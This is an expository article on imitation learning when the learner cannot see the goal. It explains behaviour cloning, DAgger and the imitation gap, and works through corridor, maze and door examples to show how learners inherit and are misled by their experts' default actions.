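# How imitation-learned agents inherit their experts' default actions, and how this is detected

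## Imitation learning when the learner cannot see the goal

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an agent, called the learner, to copy an expert. The expert provides examples that pair a situation with the action the expert would take in it, and the learner is trained to predict those actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more proficient agents, human or not. Engineers use these methods when demonstrating a task is easier than writing down a reward for it, as is often the case in robotics, driving and games.

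In a simple example, a learner searches a grid maze for a green square and sees only the cells within two steps of itself. A short program serves as the expert. When the square is in view, the program computes the shortest path and returns the first step. When the square is out of view, the program must still return one of four moves, because the training procedure needs a label for every step. The programmer arbitrarily chose "right" for this case. If the square is out of view in 60 of 100 recorded steps, those 60 steps are labeled "right" regardless of the maze, and their labels look the same in the data file as the "right" labels computed from a visible goal. A default action is a fixed answer like this one, which the expert gives whenever the goal is out of view.

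### States, observations and policies

The state of an environment is everything that affects what happens next. In the maze, it consists of the walls and the positions of the learner and the green square. An observation is the part of the state that the learner receives. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where the probabilities of all actions sum to one. Under partial observability, the observation leaves out part of the state, so the policy must use the observation $o$ instead.

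*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents the agent's limited view with a filter $f$ that maps each state to what the agent can see of it. If two states give the same $f(s)$, a policy restricted to that view must treat them alike. The paper's simplest example is a corridor with positions from $-N$ to $N$. The agent starts at 0, the goal is at one of the two ends, and the agent sees only a few cells in each direction. Until an end comes into view, the agent sees the same thing whether the goal is on the left or the right, so its policy must treat the two cases alike.

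Memory helps with some of this. A policy can use the history of observations and actions so far, either by taking a stack of recent observations as input or through a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a summary forward from step to step. An agent that has already visited the left end and found nothing can infer that the goal is on the right, even though its current observation shows only bare floor. At the first step, though, the history is empty and the goal could be at either end.

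Robots face the same difficulty in less clear-cut forms. Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026) that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, and that a robot's arm can hide the object it is reaching for.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to imitate is to treat the expert's records as an ordinary prediction problem. In behaviour cloning, the designer collects pairs of observation and expert action and fits a policy to them by supervised learning, much as one would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. Where the actions form a finite set, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

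$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid o_j)$$

Here $M$ is the number of recorded pairs, $a_j$ is the expert's action at observation $o_j$, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable parameters in the learner's network. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action, averaged over all records. The negative logarithm is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident disagreement with the expert raises the loss most. Training adjusts $\theta$ slightly after each small batch of records to lower the loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the same logarithmic loss is the basis for training language models to predict text.

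The formula includes the expert's action but not the reason for it. Whether this matters depends partly on the form of the labels. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish a hard label, which names one action ("turn right"), from a soft label, which gives a probability for each action (80% right, 20% left). A maze program that issued soft labels could put 25% on each of the four moves when the goal is out of view, and the learner's data would then show that no move was preferred. A program that returns a single move cannot record this, and its "right" has the same weight in the sum whichever branch of the code produced it.

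### Covariate shift

A cloned policy learns from situations the expert reached, but has to act in situations it reaches itself. A small mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went. The training data contains little or nothing about such situations, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake and drift further off. This mismatch between the situations in training and in use is called covariate shift.

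*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes two video-game controllers that failed in situations their experts had not demonstrated. In a kart-racing game, a human steered around a track floating in space, and a simple linear controller learned to predict the steering from the image. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that began its jump over every obstacle well in advance. The controller trained to imitate it often left Mario pressed up against an obstacle, a position that did not occur in the planner's own play.

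In the classical analysis, the cloned policy's total penalty over an episode can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon$ is the probability that the learner departs from the expert's action in situations the expert reaches, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because a mistake can happen at any step and, in the worst case, spoils all the steps after it. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the excess can reach 10 in an episode of 100 steps and 40 in an episode of 200.

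### On-policy labelling with DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner does the acting and the expert supplies the labels:

1. Let the expert act for a while, record its actions, and train a first policy on the records.
2. Let the learner act under its current policy and store the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each stored situation.
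4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In early rounds, the expert may also control a random share of the steps so that a poor first policy does not spend all its time in unhelpful states. After 15 rounds of one lap each in the kart game, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., its best version travelled an average of about 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300, and clearly outperformed the cloned controller.

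For DAgger, the excess cost over the expert is at most $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $T$ is the episode length, so for a fixed $u$ the bound grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best available policy on the situations encountered across all the rounds, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The value of $u$ is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can grow with $T$ when one wrong step ruins the episode, and the advantage over cloning then disappears. The result also requires a training procedure whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight.

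Later theory has narrowed the gap between cloning and DAgger. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method of querying the expert improves on cloning. Foster and colleagues then showed that the error of cloning with the logarithmic loss can grow only linearly with the length of the episode, provided that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy, and the network uses the same parameters at every time step. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes problems with continuous actions, such as joint torques, in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The guarantees of quadratic growth for cloning and linear growth for DAgger therefore depend on particular assumptions, and a designer cannot tell from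 them which method will do better on a given robot.

On-policy labelling can fill gaps in the training data with the expert's default actions, and this side effect matters more for inherited defaults than the growth rates do. An expert that demonstrates the task itself mostly visits the states a competent agent would visit, but under DAgger it labels the states the learner visits. If the learner enters a dead end with no green square in sight, the maze program has to label every step of the detour, and its fallback branch returns "right" each time, even when there is a wall on the right.

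### Privileged and same-view experts

When the learner cannot see the goal, the kind of label the expert gives depends on how much the expert sees. A privileged expert has information that the learner lacks. For example, the Mario planner had full access to the game's internal state, while the learner worked from features of the screen. Weihs and colleagues observe that designers of navigation tasks often build experts from shortest-path algorithms that read the environment's map. A same-view expert sees only what the learner sees, like the human who steered the kart from the game images.

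*BabyAI* (2018), a platform of grid-world tasks with written instructions, shows that a program can be a same-view expert too, at least as far as the layout is concerned. Its scripted bot keeps a record of which cells it has and has not seen, so that it uses only information it could have gained by exploring. (The bot does get its instructions in already parsed form, which the learner does not.)

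In practice the experts are a mixed group:

- People, who control a robot or a simulated character with a joystick or keyboard. Santana warns that they hesitate and overshoot turns, and that even a perfect copy of them inherits this.
- Planners and scripts. In *IndustryNav* (2025), a simulated warehouse benchmark, the path-planning algorithm A\* supplies the labels for DAgger.
- Trained models. *RAIL* (2026) describes a common recipe in robot learning: train a first policy by reinforcement learning, that is by trial and error with rewards, give it privileged information about the state, and then have a second policy with ordinary sensors imitate it. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) the first policy may know the distances to nearby obstacles while the second gets only images. In *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026)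 the private information can be the location of the goal itself.

Researchers sometimes choose an expert because it is easier to imitate. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) used the BabyAI tasks but replaced the scripted bot with experts trained by reinforcement learning, partly because BabyAI's creators had found demonstrations from such experts easier to imitate. A large language model can also serve as the expert, with a smaller model learning to reproduce its outputs.

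A privileged expert needs no default action while it can see the goal. In the corridor, it correctly chooses "left" when the goal is on the left and "right" when the goal is on the right. The learner's observation is the same in both cases, so it gets contradictory labels, and no policy based on its observations can match them all. The resulting loss in performance is the imitation gap. According to *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), the learner ends up learning a statistical average of the expert's actions.

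The maze program, by contrast, is a same-view expert, and its labels are perfectly consistent. It labels every observation without a green square "right", so the learner can match all of these labels, and its loss on those steps can fall almost to zero. The guarantees for cloning and for DAgger don't reveal the problem either, because they compare the learner with the expert, whose own performance already reflects any waste from the default. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods that copy the expert's full distribution over actions also copy arbitrary choices that make no difference to the return. In a maze where "right" is often the wrong way, the learner copies a choice that does affect the return.

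A low loss therefore shows that the learner reproduces labels the expert chose without any reason in the task, but not what the learner has learned in order to do so. It might have learned a rule that applies only when no goal is visible, or a broader bias toward the right that persists after the green square appears. The two would look identical on the 60 records without a visible goal.

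## What an expert's default action is, and what it is not

The maze program's "right" is an example of a labelling convention, a rule an expert uses to pick a label when the task does not determine which action is correct. "Does not determine" needs an exact definition, because the expert may have chosen a seemingly arbitrary label for a good reason that the data file does not record.

### A definition

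Let $x$ stand for all the information the expert has at one step: its current observation, its memory of earlier ones and the instructions for the task. Several states of the environment are usually compatible with $x$. Call the set of them $S(x)$, and let $A^*(s)$ be the set of actions that would be best for an agent that could see the whole of state $s$. The actions that are right in every state the expert cannot rule out are then

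$$C(x) = \bigcap_{s \in S(x)} A^*(s)$$

When $C(x)$ contains exactly one action, the task determines the label, as when the green square is at the end of a straight passage to the right. When $C(x)$ contains several actions, the expert has to choose among equally good actions. When $C(x)$ is empty, the right action depends on something the expert cannot see. A labelling convention is the rule for choosing the label when $C(x)$ is empty or contains more than one action.

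An action can be clearly correct even when the goal is out of view. In a dead end that opens only to the left, "left" is correct wherever the green square is. The maze program returns "right" there too, so its label on those steps is a mistake rather than a convention.

The definition depends on what the expert can see, not on what the learner sees. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a decision model receives a written description of the environment and the task, then chooses every action without seeing the environment or the reward. For such an expert, $C(x)$ can be empty even when the learner can see the goal, so the expert may attach conventional labels to observations that clearly show the correct action.

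### Kinds of convention

The simplest kind of default is a fixed action such as "right". In a maze, how much harm comes from copying it depends on the walls. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) uses mazes in which a move into a wall leaves the player in place. In such a maze, a learner that copies the default can reach a wall on its right, get the same observation at the next step, and repeat "right" until the episode ends.

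Another convention is to do nothing. A designer may prefer "stay" because a robot that holds still breaks nothing, and if the target moves, waiting for it to appear can even be sensible. If the target is stationary, the agent is stuck at once, with or without a wall. (Idle labels also cause trouble in recorded driving and robot data, for partly different reasons.)

Tie-breaks between equally short paths are easier to overlook, because the goal is visible and every label is correct. If the green square is three cells to the right and three cells up, with open floor between, there are 20 shortest paths. A program that tries "right" before "up" always takes the same one, right three times and then up three times. On the first three steps "up" would have been just as good, so half of the labels are set by convention. The expert in the mazes just mentioned always gives the same action in the same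 state, and any solver that does this must break each tie in a fixed way. Copying a tie-break does not hurt the learner's performance as long as the paths really are equal.

A search routine is a more structured kind of convention. Modular Robotics' *Mission Instructions*, a lesson for a robot kit, teaches the left-hand rule for mazes, which is to follow the wall on one's left. The rule is slow and leads through every dead end, but it works. The right hand would work equally well, so the choice is arbitrary, but the robot must not switch hands partway. An expert that picked a hand at random at every step would therefore give much worse labels than one with a fixed habit.

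A rule can also include chance. In Servo Magazine's *AI, Chatbots, and More*, a simulated robot searching for food looks slightly left or right at random when it sees none directly ahead. This is still a labelling convention because the program follows a stated rule, but a learner that copied it would not learn to prefer either side.

### What real scripted experts do

The bot that comes with the BabyAI grid worlds explores using a search routine, not a single default action. In its published code, when the bot has not yet found the object it needs, it plans a path to the nearest unseen cell. If it can't reach one, it heads for the nearest closed door, trying unlocked doors before locked ones. Its path search slightly favours going straight over turning as a tie-break. The bot's action on an exploring step therefore depends on where it has already looked.

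This matters for anyone who trains on the bot's records. Younis's dataset *optimal v0*, recorded from this bot, contains 1,000 episodes and about 52,000 steps. Each observation includes the agent's direction, an image of the 7 by 7 cells in view and the text of the mission, but not the bot's map of seen and unseen cells. A learner that uses only the current observation can therefore see identical images with different labels, because the bot had already explored the left side in one case and not in the other. A learner with memory could in principle tell the two cases apart. Despite the word "optimal" in the dataset's name, the bot may not take the shortest path to a hidden object, because no agent with its information can be sure which path that is.

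Shortest-path experts in navigation simulators, by contrast, always receive the goal's position as an input, so they need a convention only to break ties. The A\* planner that labels actions in *IndustryNav* is one such expert.

Therefore, neither the BabyAI bot nor a shortest-path planner behaves like the program that always outputs "right". That program is a simplified case, useful because its effect on a learner is easy to predict. Results about it do not necessarily apply to an expert that explores.

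### Noise, lack of skill and human habits

Random labelling noise affects a learner differently than a default does. Suppose an annotator means "left" but hits one of the other three keys at random 10% of the time. Of 1,000 labels for the same observation, about 900 will be "left", and each of the other moves will get about 33. A learner that picks the most probable action will choose "left" every time, and more data makes this more certain. The 1,000 labels from the maze program, by contrast, are all "right", and more of them only strengthen the learner's habit of choosing "right".

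A player who lacks skill can choose wrongly even when the task determines the right action. A novice who turns left when the green square is visible on the right has made an error that a better player with the same view would avoid. Two equally skilled players, however, may search an unknown maze in opposite directions. A useful way to distinguish a lack of skill from a default is to ask whether a more skilled expert with the same information would choose a different action, though people's behaviour does not always fit neatly into one category.

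In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how untrained people demonstrate a task to a robot. They recruited 40 passers-by in a university atrium. Each participant used an Xbox controller to make a six-jointed robot arm pick up one of four jars of toppings and pour it over ice cream. Participants had up to three minutes of practice and then one attempt. The researchers replayed the recordings in simulation, where two robot experts marked suboptimal behaviour and a third checked their marks. A script found the pauses, defined as one second without input.

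The annotators sorted this behaviour into four types, which the paper calls sidetracks:

- exploration, meaning movements in several dimensions that have nothing to do with completing the task, often near its beginning;
- mistakes, which do not help or do harm;
- alignment, the back-and-forth movements that bring the arm closer to its target;
- pauses.

Of the 40 participants, 33 completed the task, so most had enough skill for it. Even so, they averaged 14.5 sidetracks each, which took up about 48% of the recorded time steps. Researchers often simulate imperfect demonstrators by adding random actions to a good policy and assuming that the imperfect part is small, which fits these recordings poorly.

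The study reports structure in both the timing and the location of sidetracks. About 55% of them fell within a window of 40% around the changes from one phase of the task to the next. If that window also covers 40% of the time, the excess over an even spread is moderate. The study also reports that 52% of explorations, 59% of mistakes and 38% of pauses occurred within four seconds of a phase change, in demonstrations that lasted about 84 seconds on average. These figures are harder to interpret because the paper's wording fits two readings. With six phase changes, windows four seconds wide would cover at most 29% of a demonstration, but windows reaching four seconds to each side could cover up to 57%, which would leave almost no excess.

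Participants started and ended 73% of alignments within 0.1 metres of a jar or the ice cream cup. This is partly by definition, since the annotators counted a movement as alignment only if it lined the arm up with a target. A clearer habit was moving the arm in one dimension at a time, which participants did on 75% of the time steps when it was moving, although combined movements can be faster. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the controller, which gives each dimension its own button or stick, and to the mental effort of combining dimensions.

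The order in which a person moves the arm along its axes resembles the choice between "right" and "up" in the open room. However, the jars and the cup were in plain view, so the participants did not need a default for an unseen goal. The study covers one task and shows that people depart from the optimal path in patterns that a learner could pick up. The researchers did not train a policy on the recordings, so the study does not show whether a learner does pick them up.

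### Privileged labels and covariate shift

Moving the goal while leaving the learner's view unchanged can distinguish a privileged expert's label from a default action, because only the privileged expert's label changes with the goal.

An example from Weihs and colleagues shows why the average score cannot be used instead. An agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code that the agent must find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their positions change at random between episodes. An expert that can see which door gives 2 opens it at once. A learner that imitates this expert cannot tell which door that is, so it opens the three at random and scores an average of $(2-2-2)/3$, or about $-0.67$.

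If the expert instead sees no more than the learner and always opens door 2, its learner also scores about $-0.67$, because door 2 is the good one in a third of episodes. But this learner always opens the same door, while the first spreads its choices evenly over all three. Both learners would do better if they worked out the code, but neither expert demonstrates doing so.

Covariate shift can cause failures even when every label is correct. The shortest-path labels in *IndustryNav* point towards the goal, but according to the paper, a policy trained on a limited set of warehouse layouts may not generalise to unfamiliar ones. Training on more layouts would help with covariate shift but not with a default action, because the maze program would return "right" in the new layouts too.

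### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, one that coincided with the intended goal during training. A well-known example comes from research on cultural transmission, in which an agent picks up a behaviour from a partner within an episode. The agent had to visit a set of locations in the right order, and an expert bot was present for at least part of every training episode. Following the bot was a good way to collect reward.

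The researchers then changed the partner. With an expert bot, the agent did about as well as the expert. With an "anti-expert", a bot that visited the locations in the worst possible order, the agent kept following and scored far below a policy that moved at random. It scored about the same as random movement both when it followed a randomly moving bot and when it had no partner. The agent received its rewards as part of its observations, so it had the information to notice that it was visiting the wrong locations.

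The follower learned by reinforcement learning, with no expert labelling its actions, and what it learned was correct in training. The maze program's "right" carries no information about the goal, even in training. The follower's path also changes with its partner's, and its score ranged from expert level to below random depending on whom it followed, while an agent with an inherited default goes right whoever is nearby. A score below random is not enough to identify the cause, because an agent with an inherited default can also score that low by pushing against a wall for a whole episode.

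The two problems may overlap in one learner. Training on the label "right", which is a convention, could give an agent the wrong goal, so that it treats the right-hand side as its destination even after the green square comes into view.

### Hard cases

Sometimes a default is also the best search strategy. In the corridor with the goal at one of its two ends, a short-sighted agent does best to commit to one end and turn back only if the goal isn't there. Weihs and colleagues have the agent go right first and note that either end would work. At the start $C(x)$ is empty, so "right" is a convention, although no agent with the same view could do better on average. After the first step, the right end is closer, so continuing is better than turning back. Almost all of the arbitrariness is therefore in the first step, as with the choice of hand in the maze. If the agent sees the right end and the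 goal isn't there, the goal must be at the left end, so the task again determines the label.

Steps are harder to classify when the goal was visible earlier but is now hidden. *Using the GNTs for optimal navigation*, a textbook passage, describes a robot that sees an object while exploring and then loses sight of it behind an obstacle. The robot keeps a tree that records which parts of its surroundings have disappeared from view and where, and can use it to return to the object by an optimal path. An expert with such a memory can choose its label based on the goal even when the current image doesn't show it. A maze program that looks only at the current image would take its default action at the same step. If the expert remembers the goal but the learner does not, the label is privileged. A reviewer who sorts steps by whether the goal is in the current image will therefore count some informed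 labels as defaults, and should use the expert's whole history instead.

Annotators may also have different defaults. Suppose one person answers "right" whenever the goal is hidden, another "left" and a third "stay", and they supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the labels. Each is consistent, but the pooled labels look like noise, and a learner that cannot tell who labelled what minimizes its loss by predicting the three answers in those proportions. Its loss on these steps cannot fall below about 1.03, compared with nearly zero for a single annotator. Sorting the labels by annotator reveals the three defaults. If each person labelled a different building, the learner may use the building to distinguish their labels and learn a separate default for each building.

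### Whether a default is a bias

A default is arguably not a bias. The data format requires an action at every step, so the expert had to choose one. If the goal is equally likely to be on either side and both directions take equal effort, no other choice would have done better on average. A fixed choice can even be an advantage, as the wall-following rule shows. Some experimental evidence also supports this argument. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor task, Weihs and colleagues found that agents learned better policies from experts whose range of view was closest to their own. An expert with a short range of view has to search, and so has to settle on some convention, but copying its search helped the agents more than copying the direct path of an expert that saw further.

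That argument depends on how goals are distributed, which can change after training. Suppose a warehouse robot fetches pallets from an east aisle or a west aisle. Reaching either aisle takes two minutes, and crossing from one to the other takes four. The expert always tries the east aisle first, so a trip takes two minutes when the guess is right and six when it is wrong. During training the pallets are split evenly, so the average trip takes four minutes whichever aisle the expert tries first. Then the company moves most of its stock, leaving 90% of the pallets in the west. A robot that learned to go east first now averages $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.6$ minutes, which is 3.2 minutes longer than the 2.4 it would average by going west first.

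Any policy fitted to the old warehouse would suffer from the move. If 70% of the pallets had been in the east during training, an expert that reasoned carefully would also have gone east first, and its learner would be equally slow today. The harm therefore comes from the combination of a label and a distribution of goals. But that expert's preference would have reflected a fact about the old warehouse, and an engineer who learned that the stock had moved would know to revise it. The actual split was even and gave no reason to prefer the east, so the engineer could not have learned from the training results that the robot had a preference.

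## How training copies the default into the policy

Training adjusts the learner's action probabilities at each observation to fit the expert's labels as closely as possible, with no information about which labels came from a default. What the learner inherits therefore depends on how the expert's labels vary between situations that give it the same observation.

### Averaging over look-alike states

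Take one observation $o$, such as a view of bare floor, and all the states that produce it. Let $w(s)$ be the share of the training examples with this observation that come from state $s$, and let $\pi^E(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the expert gives action $a$ in that state. The learner has to use the same probabilities $\pi(a \mid o)$ in all of these states, so its average cross-entropy loss at $o$ is

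$$L(o) = -\sum_s w(s) \sum_a \pi^E(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid o) = -\sum_a \bar{p}(a) \ln \pi(a \mid o)$$

where $\bar{p}(a) = \sum_s w(s)\,\pi^E(a \mid s)$ is the expert's average probability of choosing $a$. The individual states have dropped out, and only the average matters. Adding and subtracting $\sum_a \bar{p}(a) \ln \bar{p}(a)$ splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(o) = -\sum_a \bar{p}(a) \ln \bar{p}(a) + \sum_a \bar{p}(a) \ln \frac{\bar{p}(a)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

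The left-hand term is the entropy of the averaged labels, which the learner cannot change. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average and the learner's policy, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi(a \mid o) = \bar{p}(a)$ for every action. The policy that minimises the loss is therefore the expert's average.

Suppose 60 of 100 labels for the same view are "right" and 40 are "left". A learner that gives "right" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.673. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.9 it is 0.984, because each of the 40 "left" labels then adds much more to the loss.

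Weihs and colleagues state this result as a proposition about policy averaging. In their notation, the learner's best imitation is

$$\pi_f^{\mathrm{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\pi^{\mathrm{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right]$$

where $f$ is the filter that produces the learner's view and $\mu$ is the distribution of states in training. The proposition assumes that the learner's network can represent every policy based on that view and that training finds the minimum, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

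The weights in this average come from the training data, so changing how often the expert visits each state changes the learned policy even if every label stays the same. The average also gives zero probability to any action that appears in none of the labels. If the expert never looks around in a given view because it already knows where the goal is, the learner's probability of looking around there goes to zero.

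### When the average equals the expert

If the expert uses the same action probabilities in all the states that look alike, their average is the expert's own policy and the learner can copy it exactly. *RAIL* writes this condition for a teacher $T$ and a student $S$ as

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

which means that once the student's observation is known, the rest of what the teacher sees makes no difference to the teacher's action.

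A same-view expert meets the condition as long as the learner also has whatever memory the expert uses. The maze program meets it without any memory. In a view without a green square, the program's average probability of "right" is 1 and the entropy is zero, so the policy copies the default exactly.

The learner doesn't have to start with the expert's knowledge to meet the condition. In the four-door task of Weihs and colleagues, the code for the safe door is the same in every episode, so an expert that always enters it gives the same labels each time, and the learner can memorise them. The learner can't memorise which of the other doors holds the reward of 2, because that changes between episodes. A default action is also constant, so the learner picks it up as easily as a useful fact.

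The comparison of experts with different ranges of view in the two-dimensional corridor provides some experimental support. Weihs and colleagues trained 25 learners for each combination of the learner's and the expert's range of view, and tested each learner on 200 episodes. Learners came close to the best possible episode length when the two ranges were equal, and did much worse when the expert could see even slightly farther than they could. But the largest differences in range did not always produce the worst learners.

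Even when the expert and learner could see equally far, some runs didn't produce a good copy. The researchers counted a run as successful if it came within 5% of the optimum after 300,000 training steps. When the learner always chose the moves and the expert labelled them, all 25 runs succeeded with a view of one cell in each direction, but only 52% did with a view of five cells. With a version of DAgger that gradually handed control from the expert to the learner, the success rate fell to 8% at seven cells. The network could represent every policy based on the learner's view, so limited capacity didn't cause the failures. Weihs and colleagues suspect that the learners explored too little to reach the states where imitation is easier. These experts followed a search strategy, not a fixed default, and the reported measure was episode length, so the results support exact copying but don't show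 which direction a learner inherited.

### A default expert in the corridor

The effect of a default is easy to calculate in a corridor of 21 cells, numbered −10 to 10. The agent starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The agent sees one cell in each direction, so it sees the right end from cell 9 and the left end from cell −9. Weihs and colleagues call this task 1D-Lighthouse, here with $N = 10$ and a range of view of 1.

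The expert sees what the learner sees, remembers what it has seen, and goes right by default. If the goal is on the right, the expert reaches it in 10 steps. If the goal is on the left, the expert walks 9 steps to cell 9, sees that the right end is empty, and walks 19 steps back to cell −10, for a total of 28. The mean is 19 steps, which is the lowest possible mean for an agent with the same view.

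A learner with memory can copy this expert perfectly, and it does not need much memory. Knowing its own previous move is enough:

- At the start, or if the previous move was "right", an empty view means "right".
- If the previous move was "left", an empty view means "left", because the agent has already turned back.
- If an end is in view, the agent moves towards the goal if it is there and away from the end if it isn't.

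These rules reproduce every label, so the loss can approach zero, and the learner also averages 19 steps. As long as the goals are evenly split, the inherited default does not raise this average.

Now suppose that the goal is on the left in 90% of episodes. The learner that goes right first takes an average of $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 28 = 26.2$ steps. A copy of an expert that goes left by default would take $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 28 = 11.8$. Both learners copy their experts equally well, so they have the same loss. Training the first learner on episodes with the new split does not help if the same expert supplies the labels, because that expert still chooses "right" at the start of every episode.

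A default of "stay" is worse. The expert stands at cell 0 and labels every step "stay", and the learner copies it with zero loss and never finds the goal. On-policy labelling adds a few useful examples, since a half-trained learner may wander as far as cell 9 and get a sensible label there. But the expert labels every step on the way "stay" until an end comes into view, so the finished learner never reaches the ends of the corridor, where it has learned the right actions.

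### The same default without memory

A learner that sees only its current view cannot distinguish the way out from the way back when that view is empty, so it learns from all the labels the default-right expert gives to empty views. In an episode with the goal on the right, the expert gives 9 "right" labels as it crosses cells 0 to 8. With the goal on the left, it gives the same 9 labels on the way out, then 17 "left" labels on the way back from cell 8 to cell −8. Over one episode of each, 18 of the 35 labels are "right", so the learner's best probability for "right" in an empty view is about 51%.

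The learner's behavior then depends on how it turns its probabilities into moves. Designers often have a trained policy take its most probable action. In this corridor, that rule turns a 51% majority for "right" on bare floor into moving right every time. When the goal is on the left, the learner walks to cell 9 and sees the empty end, where every training label was "left", so it steps back to cell 8. There it sees bare floor again and moves right, so it alternates between cells 8 and 9 forever.

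The learner fails in half of all episodes in this corridor, where the expert never fails. Its loss on empty views is about 0.693, practically the same as a coin flip's. If one of the 35 labels changed from "right" to "left", the majority would reverse and the learner would always go left on an empty view instead of right. A reviewer who saw only the finished policy might wrongly conclude that the data strongly favored the direction it takes.

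The learner can escape by choosing its moves at random according to the probabilities, but this is slow. With an 18 in 35 chance of moving right on each empty view, it takes about 375 steps on average to reach a goal on the left, compared with 28 for the expert.

On-policy labelling does not solve this problem, since no fixed answer to an empty view is right on both journeys. While the learner is stuck at the right end, the expert remembers that this end is empty and labels each visit to cell 8 "left". After enough of these labels, "left" becomes the majority label for an empty view, and the learner goes left. When the goal is on the right, the learner then gets stuck at the left end, where the expert labels its empty views "right". The majority can change back and forth from round to round.

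### A privileged expert and the imitation gap

Suppose instead that the expert sees the whole corridor and always moves towards the goal. The learner acts, remembers everything it has seen and done, and gets the expert's label at every step. Until the learner sees one end of the corridor, the goal is equally likely to be on either side, so half of the labels for any such history are "left" and half are "right". By the averaging result, the learner moves each way with probability 0.5.

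A random walk that starts at 0 takes an average of $9^2 = 81$ steps to reach cell 9 or −9. From there, the goal is equally likely to be in view one step away or 19 steps away at the other end, so the mean total is $81 + (1 + 19)/2 = 91$ steps. The privileged expert takes 10 steps, but the learner should be compared with an average of 19, the best that any agent with its view can do. It can reach that average by copying the less informed default-right expert.

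Memory also affects how many steps a coin-flipping learner takes. If it forgets an empty end once that end is out of view, it restarts its random walk from there, and its average rises to 244 steps.

In a corridor that extends $N$ cells in each direction, with a view of $i$ cells, the coin-flipping learner with memory takes $(N-i)^2 + N$ steps on average, and the best policy takes $2N - i$. With $N = 10$, widening the view from one cell to five reduces the learner's average from 91 to 35, while the best policy's average falls only from 19 to 15. With $N = 100$ and a view of one cell, the learner averages 9,901 steps and the best policy 199.

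A default expert is still not better in general. If the goal is on the left in 90% of episodes, the privileged expert's labels average to 90% "left", and its learner needs about 14 steps, compared with 11.8 for the left-first learner and 26.2 for the right-first one. Averaging the privileged labels preserves information about where goals tend to be, whereas the default label contains none because it is the same wherever the goal is.

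A learner can always go the same direction even if the expert had no default. If 51% of the privileged expert's labels for an empty view happen to be "right" in a finite sample, a learner that sees only its current view and takes the most probable action will always go right in that view. The preference then comes from chance and the rule for choosing actions.

In the door task, which Weihs and colleagues call PoisonedDoors, a wrong choice is final. With $N$ doors instead of four, of which one needs the code and one of the others holds the reward of 2, a learner that imitates the privileged expert scores an average of

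$$-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}$$

In theory, pure imitation scores an average of 0 with three doors, about −0.67 with four and −1.6 with eleven, while an agent that knows the code always scores 1. With four doors and a ten-symbol code, the researchers measured −0.59 for pure imitation and 0 for pure reinforcement learning. They reported the expected score of the best of ten training settings, which may explain why the imitation score is slightly above the theoretical average.

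Further training with rewards often improves an imitating agent, but here it would start from a policy that never attempts the code. The code has ten symbols with three options each, so there are 59,049 possible combinations. Weihs and colleagues argue that starting from imitation is strictly worse than starting without it.

Their light-switch tasks show that averaging the expert's actions doesn't teach the agent to look for information. The agent has to cross a dark grid with obstacles and can turn on the light. The expert knows the shortest path, so it never touches the switch. In the version with walls, the imitation methods scored 0.96 out of 1 when the light was always on and 0.11 when the agent had to switch it on once. In the version with deadly lava, their scores fell from 0.88 to 0. Reinforcement learning alone scored no better than 0.12 in any of these tasks, so the tasks are hard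 for other reasons as well. An expert that saw only darkness might press the switch by default, and copying that default would then help.

### Taking one's own moves as evidence

The coin-flipping learner got its labels while it was acting. Offline cloning from recordings of the same privileged expert gives a different result. Each recording is either ten moves to the left or ten moves to the right, and both kinds are equally common. A learner with memory chooses its first move at random and then keeps repeating it, because the expert does so in every recording. The learner acts as though its own first move were evidence of where the goal is.

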